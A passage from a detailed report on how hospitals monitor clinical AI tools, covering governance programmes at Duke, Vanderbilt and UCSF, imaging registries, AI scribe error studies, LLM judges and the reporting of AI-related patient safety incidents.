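Duke's programme requires each model to pass a series of checkpoints as it moves from development into use, and a model that fails one goes no further. Hussein and colleagues note that the programme covered 52 models by the time Duke published the framework. If a repeat audit of each model took the 75 hours that Stanford's auditors estimated for their own, auditing all 52 once a year would occupy nearly two full-time staff.

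Duke University (2026) describes the current programme as combining evaluation, oversight and continuing monitoring in the health system's normal operations. This is better than a research project, which ends when its grant does. But the count of 52 shows only how many models came under the rules. It does not show how closely anyone has examined them, how many developed faults or how many Duke switched off.

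In *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied what prospective users at Vanderbilt need from a tool that monitors AI across the whole organisation. They call this kind of oversight "algorithmovigilance", by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the tracking of side effects after a drug goes on sale. The resulting design is the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS).

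Asking users what they need first is a sound way to avoid building an unused dashboard, but a study of needs cannot show whether the finished system finds faults. Vanderbilt's separate analysis of its suicide-risk model is more informative about this, because it traced an apparent collapse in performance to the model's use on a much broader group of patients.

That case also shows the risk of responding to faults with fixed rules. The Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit that highlights Vanderbilt's work, recommends a named steward for each model, a board that includes safety and IT leaders, and a set sequence of pausing the tool, recalibrating it, and retiring it if necessary. This sequence is easy to follow under pressure, but recalibrating the suicide-risk model would have addressed the wrong problem, since the model worked about as well as before in its original patients. The steward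 needs time to diagnose the fault after pausing a tool and before trying to fix it.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has concentrated on choosing what to measure. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a process in which panellists score possible measures for importance and feasibility. Measures that score at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility go forward. Smaller groups then decide which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse them, and the full panel reviews the result before the whole health system adopts it.

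Setting a lower bar for feasibility than for importance is a good choice because it keeps some measures that take effort. Even so, a measure with the top score for importance and a 4 for feasibility would be dropped, and whether an alert prevents deaths could easily be such a measure. Hospitals that select measures this way should keep a list of the important ones they rejected, so that staff don't take a dashboard full of green lights as a sign that someone has checked everything.

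UW Health reports that its staff stopped having coders check an ambient scribe's notes by hand because it took too long. Accounts of abandoned monitoring methods are rare, and they are useful to other hospitals, which would otherwise discover the same problems themselves.

These centres don't regard themselves as typical. The abstract for *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, an American Medical Informatics Association panel moderated by UCSF's Sara Murray, acknowledges that few health systems have robust processes for continuously monitoring AI in real use.

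Outside these programmes, health systems do withdraw AI tools, but often for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch because installing it proved far more complex than the vendor had said, its chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review for *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. Hospitals can easily see that a tool is hard to install or that nobody uses it, but a ten-point drop in a sepsis alert's sensitivity is not obvious. The number of tools they have retired is therefore a poor measure of how well they monitor the rest.

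### Imaging platforms and shared registries

Imaging departments have a particular need for monitoring but have been slow to adopt it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of American hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. In 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advised every institution that uses AI to include performance oversight in its local governance. Their statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, advises users to expect a fixed model to get worse over time as scanners, settings and patients change. This is a prudent planning assumption, though several of the tools that researchers have followed remained stable while they were monitored.

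PACS-AI, an imaging platform installed at six Canadian hospitals, builds much of this oversight into the software. It shows clinicians a model only if the model has a label stating its intended use, the patients it suits, its known failures and the date of its last validation. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* explains that the platform records each result with its inputs, the time, the model version and what the clinician did next.

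Clinicians can rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire with a fixed list of reasons. This improves on a plain agree-or-disagree button because a reviewer can see whether clinicians are objecting to poor images or to wrong answers. However, busy clinicians still rate only some results.

If a model breaches a limit, it returns to silent running for another validation. If that does not fix the problem, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. Few hospitals could go back to an earlier version of a commercial tool that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor decides which version is available. These safeguards are also features of the platform, and hospitals that install the same software could still differ in whether anyone reads the logs.

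A shared registry would let hospitals compare results for the same product. If a bleed detector's results start to differ from radiologists' readings at one hospital, the likely cause is local, such as a new scanner. If this happens at every hospital in the week after an update, the cause is almost certainly the vendor's update. A hospital that sees only its own results cannot easily tell which kind of problem it has.

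The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI is the obvious American example of a shared imaging registry. No published study seems to show that it, or any other such registry, has caught a failing product sooner than hospitals would have alone. Fang and colleagues report that the college has begun to develop an accreditation process for imaging AI, and they want it to include real-time monitoring. Participation may matter more than technology. The hospitals that volunteer for a registry are likely to be those that already have staff to monitor AI, while those that would gain most from pooled data are the least able to send any.

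### Benefit or only feasibility?

Most of this evidence shows that monitoring can be done. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* warns against citing studies of very different designs as though they supported the same claims about deployment, which is an easy mistake to make here. Fang and colleagues tested a method on a set of scans, Salwei and colleagues studied what users need, and Duke's count of models shows that one organisation can bring dozens of tools under common rules.

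The more persuasive accounts describe a fault that monitoring revealed. Stanford found that the PAD model's process measures were below their thresholds, and Mayo Clinic found through weekly counts that two radiology algorithms had stopped receiving scans. Faults like these could have lasted for months in a hospital that waited for complaints.

It is much harder to say whether patients did better as a result. The rate of investigation for PAD rose after Stanford changed the workflow, but there was apparently no comparison group. Stanford acted because the figures were low, and an unusually low figure tends to rise the next time even if nothing is done. More investigations would help patients only if they led to useful treatment.

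Success stories leave out the rest of a programme's work. A team that found two real faults might also have investigated 40 false alarms, or missed three other faults that no one has noticed yet. A hospital deciding whether to copy the programme needs those figures too. The staff who run a programme usually write the account of it, and they understandably want to present it well. They also know it better than any outsider, so the remedy is to ask them for fuller records that include the false alarms.

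A hospital can justify the simplest checks without such evidence. Counting how often an algorithm runs takes little work and can reveal that it is receiving no scans, in which case it can't help anyone. The case is weaker for more demanding measures, such as quarterly audits or five extra models for every imaging tool, because the same staff time might do more good elsewhere.

Hospitals could test those parts fairly cheaply with a drill. A tester would run a copy of a tool on old records, introduce a known fault such as a missing blood result, and time how long the monitoring team took to notice it and find the cause. Twenty drills would give a detection rate, which none of the published accounts described here provides. Serious failures are probably too rare at any one hospital to show whether monitoring prevents harm, so testing that would require a far larger study in which many hospitals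 started their programmes at different, randomly chosen times.

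## Monitoring of AI scribes and other generative tools

A visit note has no single correct version, so a hospital can't verify it the way it can eventually verify a deterioration alert, and even clinicians disagree about what makes a good note. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians wrote separate scoring criteria for the same visits, and software used each set to rank ten AI-written notes per visit. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a median Kendall's tau between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version of the tool (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

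A scribe can leave something out, invent something, or attach a fact to the wrong person. Some inventions are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". A plausible but wrong dose is much harder to notice, and an omission leaves no incorrect text for a reader to catch.

Some methods for monitoring risk scores also work for AI scribes. Counting failed or late outputs is as useful for a scribe as for an alert. Small sample sizes are less of a problem, since one scribe can write thousands of notes a month. Deciding whether each note is right takes the most work.

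### Time saved and note quality

Health systems mostly measure whether scribes save time and reduce burnout. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study in which Rotenstein and others followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than the trend among other clinicians would predict. In *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, Garewal (2026) writes that the Permanente Medical Group reported saving 15,791 hours and that 82% of its doctors said their work satisfaction had improved.

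These figures matter to an overworked doctor, but they don't measure accuracy. They can even improve as safety gets worse, because a doctor who signs every draft unread saves the most time. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, notes that deployment studies measure time and burden but not whether clinicians catch errors.

Researchers who do assess quality often use the PDQI-9, a nine-item rating scale for clinical notes, but it may be too subjective for monitoring. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which two people's scores for the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

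### How often scribes make errors

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) is one of the few studies of scribe errors in real visits. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, 31 volunteer doctors used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors and for the harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

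| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the error posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Omissions were the most common error, but invented information was about twice as likely to be serious. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the rated drafts were typical, the whole pilot produced about 400 drafts with serious errors.

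The true error rate could be higher, because doctors rated their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, and could not count errors they had not noticed. The figures also describe drafts before correction, and the study does not show how many errors remained in signed notes.

Fox and three colleagues, whose company, Composo, runs its own AI judges, looked for errors more systematically. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, so no real patients were involved. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

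The result depended heavily on the instructions given to the reviewing model. Under the strict standard, 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes had errors. When Fox and colleagues told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5% of the same notes. A hospital that reworded its review instructions between two quarters could therefore see its measured error rate more than triple even if the scribe had not changed.

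Hospitals also need to compare an AI scribe's error rate with that of doctors, who make mistakes in their own notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, but a hospital that audits only its AI notes could easily blame the scribe for errors that were common before the hospital adopted it.

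### A study of an agent inside the health record

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, from April 2026, gives an unusually full account of monitoring a generative tool, Hyperscribe. The tool belongs to the EHR company Canvas Medical, and its users work in practices that run Canvas's software. Canvas funded the study and employs four of the nine authors. The other five helped evaluate the tool.

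During a visit, Hyperscribe processes the audio in short segments. It transcribes each segment, labels the speakers, and picks out instructions, such as starting a drug. It then fills in the details of each instruction and turns it into a command that updates the chart, for instance by adding a diagnosis or preparing a prescription. It can issue only certain types of command. The software can log each step, which lets engineers find where an error began.

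#### The controlled experiments

Canvas tested seven versions on 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. An AI model then scored the notes against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The score is

(sum of each criterion's weight × how fully the note meets it) ÷ (sum of the weights).

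Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recording a new dose, 3 for the follow-up plan and 2 for not repeating the existing chart. A note that earns half the points for the follow-up plan and full points for the rest scores (5 + 1.5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 85%.

The median score was 83% to 84% for the first four versions and 94% to 95% for the last three. It rose when Canvas moved to newer underlying models. Earlier changes to the prompts, the data format and the way the tool detected instructions had barely affected the median.

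These scores are better for comparing versions than for judging safety. All the weights are positive, and every rubric had to cover completeness and repetition, but covering fabricated information was optional. A note with the correct dose and a made-up allergy might still score 100%, unless the clinician had included a criterion that ruled out the error.

The way Canvas selected rubrics also inflated the measured agreement between clinicians and the AI scorer. Canvas accepted a rubric only if the scorer, using it, put the clinician's favourite note above the clinician's least favourite in every run. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created passed, so Canvas had removed much of the disagreement before measuring agreement.

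#### Feedback, technical logs and costs

Clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, in 39% of comments, was that the tool had failed to produce the right chart entries, often because the plan was too brief. The recording controls were the subject of 21% of comments, the level of detail 17%, and statements attributed to the wrong person 7%. One clinician reported that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's.

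Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The study does not report how many visits the comments covered, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Any clinicians who had stopped using the tool would probably also have stopped commenting.

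The technical logs showed a median processing time of 8.1 seconds per segment. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, usually output in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. Cost tracking showed that using smaller models for the simpler steps cut running costs by 20% to 30% with no measurable loss in rubric scores.

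| Channel | What it revealed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric tests | The gain from newer models | Misheard audio, awkward controls, inventions that no criterion covers |
| Clinician feedback | Brief plans, wrong attributions, confusing controls | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Technical logs | Slow steps and badly formatted output | Well-formed notes that are false |
| Cost tracking | Savings from smaller models | Any change in quality |

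Two of the channels seem to conflict. According to the study, changes to the prompts and data format ended the complaints about brief plans, yet similar changes barely moved the rubric scores. The rubrics may not have captured what annoyed clinicians, or the newer models may have ended the complaints instead. The study had no comparison group that could show which explanation is right.

Feedback also raised "cross-patient data contamination", which the study lists as an example of an issue that had an unclear cause and needed longer investigation. Testing one patient's case at a time would be unlikely to reveal this problem. The study gives no further details, though information from one patient reaching another's chart would be more dangerous than most of the faults it discusses at length.

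### Four ways to check generated text

#### Clinicians' edits

Software can compare each AI draft with the signed note at almost no cost. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34%, though they reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated. Much of their editing was presumably stylistic.

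Hospitals can learn more from what clinicians change in AI-drafted notes than from how much they change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes from two vendors' scribes at UC Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 27% involved medications, and 3% involved tone. One edit changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. A hospital could track corrections to drugs and diagnoses separately from rewording. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study did not measure errors they left uncorrected.

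When doctors edit drafts less, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The share of drafted replies to patients' messages that staff use is also hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts. The software had drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so low use was a poor measure of the drafts' quality.

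#### Ratings

Thumbs-up buttons have the same bias as the agree-or-disagree buttons in radiology, because the people who click may not be typical. Even when UC Davis formally asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts and sent regular reminders, the median doctor rated only 11. Entering a rating usually took less than 40 seconds.

#### Sampled review

Reviewing a random sample avoids this bias if the hospital chooses the notes and someone other than the clinician who signed them checks them against the recording. Some organisations rely on clinicians to audit their own notes, as the medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* did, but a doctor who missed an invented symptom when signing a note may well miss it again when auditing it.

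Detecting a doubling of serious errors, from 5% to 10% of drafts, requires reviewing about 430 notes in each period, according to the formula used earlier for sensitivity. The UC Davis pilot produced that many in about four days, so the limit is reviewers' time. Reviewers also need written standards and occasional checks that they still agree with one another, because the standard can greatly affect the error count.

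#### A second model as judge

An AI judge can read every note, but it is much better at catching false statements than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues at Composo tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) by planting a single error in each of several hundred notes and checking whether a judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. Eight standard judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

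The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of correct notes. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, as at UC Davis, and the rest were correct, the judge would flag about 66 of the 180 and about 51 of the 820 correct notes. These estimates may be optimistic, because the thresholds from the test did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

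A judge can also share the scribe's errors. If both work from a transcript with the wrong dose, the judge will pass a note that repeats it. Two models trained on similar text may also make the same wrong assumption, such as that a patient on metformin must have diabetes. Using a judge from a different company helps with shared assumptions, but catching transcript errors requires someone to listen to the audio.

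The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests using LLM judges to select notes for clinicians to examine. This is sensible, though clinicians may just agree with the judge. In the study of three scribes, two clinicians examined 46 suspected errors without knowing which the AI panel had rejected, and called 45 genuine, including all 13 the panel had rejected. The panel may have been too strict, or people asked to confirm an error may tend to find one.

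A reasonable programme would use a judge and the edit data to pick out suspicious notes every week. It would also review a random sample of notes, which is better for estimating how often errors occur and is needed to find the errors the judge misses.

### When the vendor changes the model

In the Hyperscribe experiments, a new underlying model raised the median score by about 11 points. An update could also make notes worse, and a hospital may not know about it. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of their three commercial scribes, so they could record only the dates on which each one wrote its notes.

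A hospital can still test a scribe on a fixed set of cases, as with a risk score, by replaying recordings of scripted consultations every month. Generated text can vary between runs, so staff should replay each recording several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. The set should include cases that are likely to cause errors, such as a telephone call with no examination or a treatment that the doctor proposes and then withdraws. Two of the scribes recorded that a thumb splint had been fitted, although the doctor had changed it to a wrist brace.

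If an update introduces a fault, the hospital needs to know which notes it affected. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. Scout gives each reusable task an identifier and logs each response with its citations, cost and any feedback, so staff can rerun a task after a model change and trace the users who received a faulty answer. An AI judge should also be tracked and retested, because an update to the judge can by itself change the measured error rate.

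### Is a clinician's signature enough?

Many hospitals and vendors treat the clinician's signature as the main safeguard. They have a decent case, since the clinician was in the room, knows the patient and is responsible for the note. The edits at UC Irvine show that clinicians do correct drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If review works that well, extra monitoring might seem a waste of money.

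However, that figure comes from dictation, where the clinician chose the words and can recognise a wrong one. An AI scribe selects what goes into the note, so the reviewer also has to recall anything it left out. *From authoring to editing* notes that the safeguard depends on the reviewer being competent and the review taking place, and that published evidence on scribes establishes neither.

The indirect evidence is mixed. At UC Davis, doctors left 15% of 960 drafts unedited. They may have read those drafts and found nothing wrong, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems. Among 141 British general practitioners who used scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation and 16% a tenth of it or less, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*.

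Staff who trust an AI tool may also review its output less. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation every week. These users said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted it more tended to check less. Nearly two-thirds had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care. The figures are self-reported, and they may not apply to AI scribes in the United States because these users had chosen a consumer chatbot themselves.

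Small differences in how well doctors review drafts would add up over many notes. If 53 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, doctors who catch 90% of them will let about five into the record, while doctors who catch half will let in about 27. A hospital can't tell how many errors its doctors catch just by checking that every note is signed.

A doctor who corrects a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note protects that patient, but even if doctors caught every error, the hospital would learn nothing about the tool unless someone collected the corrections. Requiring a doctor's signature is still worthwhile because it is the only check before a note enters the record. To find out how well this check works, a hospital could have someone other than the signer compare a random sample of signed notes with the drafts and recordings, which it would have to keep long enough for the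 comparison.

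## How AI-related safety incidents are reported

When an AI error harms a patient or nearly does, staff can file a safety report, and the hospital's safety team looks for the cause. These reports can reveal failures that a monthly performance chart would not show, but only if someone records that an AI tool was involved.

A hypothetical case in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) shows how that detail can get lost. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to refill her methotrexate. Her old records list a 10 mg dose but no frequency, and her pill bottle is labeled "daily". The usual schedule is weekly, and daily doses can be fatal. An AI assistant advises the doctor to refill the daily prescription. To extend the case, suppose the doctor agrees and ten days later the patient is in hospital with mouth ulcers and a very low blood count.

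### How AI's part goes unrecorded

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they rarely see the AI tools used in their care. A patient could complain about her prescription without knowing that software had recommended it.

The ward staff see a colleague's name on the prescription. They may well blame the colleague, who did make a mistake, and not investigate further. If they do file a report, the form probably has fields for the drug, the dose and the harm. Mui and colleagues note that safety reporting systems are not usually designed to keep the details needed to investigate AI, such as the tool's input, its output and the version in use.

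Some AI errors go unreported. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs data science at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, asks whether it counts as a safety event when a clinician ignores an inappropriate AI recommendation. She suspects that many clinicians see this as a normal part of working with AI. If the doctor had corrected the methotrexate error without reporting it, the next doctor might have received the same advice.

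Hospitals complain to the vendor separately from filing their own incident reports, and a hospital has no reason to complain if its report mentions only a doctor and a drug. If it does complain, the vendor will need the assistant's input and output, which the hospital may not have kept. Vendors can also struggle to get answers. One manufacturer told the FDA in a report that it had tried several times to contact the user and had heard nothing.

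The FDA publishes such reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but only for products that legally count as medical devices, so the methotrexate case might not qualify. If it did, the report would be labelled a malfunction, an injury or a death. "Injury" would describe what happened to the patient, but none of the labels would show that the software gave bad advice while running normally.

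### The Duke-Margolis white paper

In March 2026, Duke University's Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy published a white paper by Joyce and colleagues proposing ways to close these gaps. They drew on a September 2025 expert workshop, whose participants included staff from health systems, Epic, Google and the FDA, and on separate calls with health systems and policy specialists. These consultations are useful for learning what informed people think goes wrong, but they did not measure how many hospitals have these problems or how often AI harms patients.

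The white paper describes clear accountability for each AI tool as essential but "often lacking in practice", which fits the responsibility vacuum that interviewees described. It also finds no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI.

The white paper's first remedy is an AI inventory, which a safety officer in the methotrexate case could use to find out that the clinic had an AI assistant and whom to call about it. The paper also suggests adding an AI flag to the hospital's existing safety reports instead of creating a second reporting system. An AI specialist would then review each report that might involve an AI tool, and serious cases would go to the governance committee and, if necessary, senior leaders.

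Duke Health already works roughly this way. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. The reviewer records the severity, cause and steps taken, including for near misses. Complaints that don't involve safety events, such as a tool being awkward to use, go into a separate database. One of the white paper's three authors works in Duke's AI governance programme. The paper gives no figures for how many events the flag has identified.

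A flag works only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved, and the ward staff in the methotrexate case would not. A hospital could partly solve this by having its software add the flag automatically whenever the patient's record shows recent AI output. Many of these flags would be irrelevant. For example, a patient who slipped in the bathroom may have had an earlier note written by an AI scribe. A specialist could dismiss most of the irrelevant flags quickly.

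Medicare now gives clinicians a small incentive to record safety incidents involving AI. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, they can earn credit in a Medicare payment programme by recording "AI-attributable events", including near misses, and documenting how they look for the cause. The definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so a hospital that followed it literally would count errors from simple drug-interaction alerts as AI events and have trouble separating them from errors caused by AI.

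### Reviewing AI failures like surgical complications

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn what should change, without blaming individuals. Mui and colleagues propose a similar review for AI errors and near misses. A standing group of clinicians, informatics specialists and safety staff would examine each case, with pharmacists or other experts as needed. The group would be independent of the people who develop the hospital's AI or deal with its vendors, and would have the authority to assign fixes and follow up on them.

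The methotrexate case would go through five steps:

1. A ward pharmacist recognises the overdose and reports it.
2. The prescribing doctor fills in a form with the assistant's input, its answer and what a safe answer would have been, in this case a warning to verify the dose before refilling.
3. Investigators save the logs and find out which version was running and whether the hospital had approved the tool for refills.
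4. The group meets and classifies the failure.
5. Each repair gets an owner and a deadline, and the group follows it up.

The classification has four parts. The trigger was incomplete records and a pill bottle labeled "daily". The mechanism was that the assistant relied on the label and missed a well-known danger. The clinical pathway, or effect on care, was an unsafe drug recommendation. Corrective actions could include a fixed rule that blocks daily methotrexate prescriptions and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

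A review that looked only at the doctor might end with a reminder to be careful. The fixed rule would also protect other patients, whether the next mistake came from the assistant or a person. If the logs were missing, the group would still classify the case as well as it could and treat their absence as a fault to repair.

No one appears to have tested the process on real incidents. Mui and colleagues tried the classification on five invented cases, using commercial language models to generate the unsafe advice. Two of the four authors classified each case and agreed on all 20 judgements, four per case. Their agreement is weak evidence of reliability, because the two had helped create the scheme and had the complete input and output for every case. Hospital reviewers would often have neither advantage. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs testing across hospitals, and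 that reviewers will mainly see cases in which a clinician recognised AI's involvement.

### What the FDA's device reports contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 devices. *From model failure to system harm* cites an earlier analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices instead of reports and added safety notices from 18 European countries.

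| Analysis | Coverage | Result | How researchers classified events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 devices, 2010 to 2023 | 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths | The FDA's labels, compared with some of the written descriptions |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 36 devices with reports | 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death | The same three labels |
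| Earlier analysis | 25 devices, 2015 to 2021 | 266 reports, 43 of them describing harm | Two researchers read each description and separated faults in the device from faults in its use |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices, up to August 2024 | 77 devices with at least one report or notice | International codes for device problems, in 27 groups |

All four analyses use the same database, so their counts overlap and cannot be added together.

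Few of these reports concern the tools that hospitals most need to monitor. In the data from Babic and colleagues, 319 of the 943 reports were about a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and 275 were about a blood glucose system that people use at home. (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table account for 776 reports, or 82%.) In the earlier analysis, 184 of the 266 reports came from a single mammography device, and most of those described mechanical failures, such as parts that moved unexpectedly, which reveal almost nothing about the device's AI.

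The labels can also be misleading. Both deaths in the data from Babic and colleagues involved users of the glucose system, and neither report linked the death to the device. One "injury" followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly found no problem, an error the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. The reports also leave out basic information. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general.

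Some AI failures, including poor calibration, cannot be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the tool predicts an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. No doctor would notice this from one patient, so no one would file a report.

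A lack of reports is poor evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of the 903 devices had been recalled, and 22 of these had no matching report or safety notice. The researchers had to search by manufacturer and product name, so they may have missed some matches, but a hospital that checked MAUDE before buying one of those 22 devices could easily have found nothing.

### What hospitals report in Pennsylvania

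Pennsylvania has the largest state database of patient safety reports. Hospitals there must report events whether or not they caused harm, and the state received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. About 4% of its reports describe serious events.

Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched a limited sample of these reports for mentions of AI. Very few listed AI as a cause. In most of the reports that mentioned it, AI had prevented or detected a problem, for example by finding something important on a scan that a person had missed. In several, software predicted that a patient was about to leave the bed, but staff could not get there before the patient fell. In one of the few cases where AI contributed to the problem, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to identify an urgent finding.

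The article doesn't give the number of reports or explain how they were found and classified, so its "very few" cannot be compared with the FDA counts. The pattern also doesn't show that AI prevents more errors than it causes. Everyone involved knows that AI played a part when software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, but if a doctor follows bad advice from software, the error may go unnoticed for months and the report may never mention AI. Taylor recognises that such events may be underreported and asks hospitals to write "AI" and the product's name in every relevant report.

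Reports can be useful without statistics. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse who noticed one night that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms. She tested her colleagues' pagers, found that none worked, and reported the problem. The failure affected the whole hospital, and engineers fixed it within about two and a half hours. No AI was involved, but nurses could similarly fail to notice that an AI tool's alerts about deteriorating patients had stopped reaching them.

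### Why report counts cannot give rates

A hospital can't use MAUDE alone to calculate how often a tool causes harm. The database includes only the errors that someone noticed, attributed to the device and reported, and it doesn't record how many times staff used the tool.

In a hypothetical example, clinicians use tool A 100,000 times and it makes 100 harmful errors, of which they report 20. They use tool B 10,000 times and it makes 50 harmful errors, of which they report two. Tool A has ten times as many reports, but each use of tool B is five times as likely to cause harm (0.5% compared with 0.1%). Dividing reports by uses would not correct this, because clinicians reported 20% of tool A's errors and only 4% of tool B's. Both tools would have one report per 5,000 uses and look equally safe.

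The share of errors that people report can differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may simply have manufacturers who take reporting seriously. Jones says that reports in Pennsylvania more often increase because staff recognise and report more events than because more events happen. Hospitals that add an AI flag can therefore expect their count of AI incidents to rise, which would not prove that the tools have become more dangerous.

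Comparing reports from before and after a product gains AI has the same weakness. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. More reports since then could mean that the AI made surgery riskier, or that surgeons used the system more often or became more willing to report problems. A rise would be a good reason to investigate, but investigators would need to know how many operations used each version.

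### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

The patient-safety non-profit ECRI has collected reports of device problems since 1972 and now also accepts reports about AI tools and AI-enabled devices, so a hospital can report a problem with an ambient scribe that the FDA does not regulate. The service is free and confidential, and it covers errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

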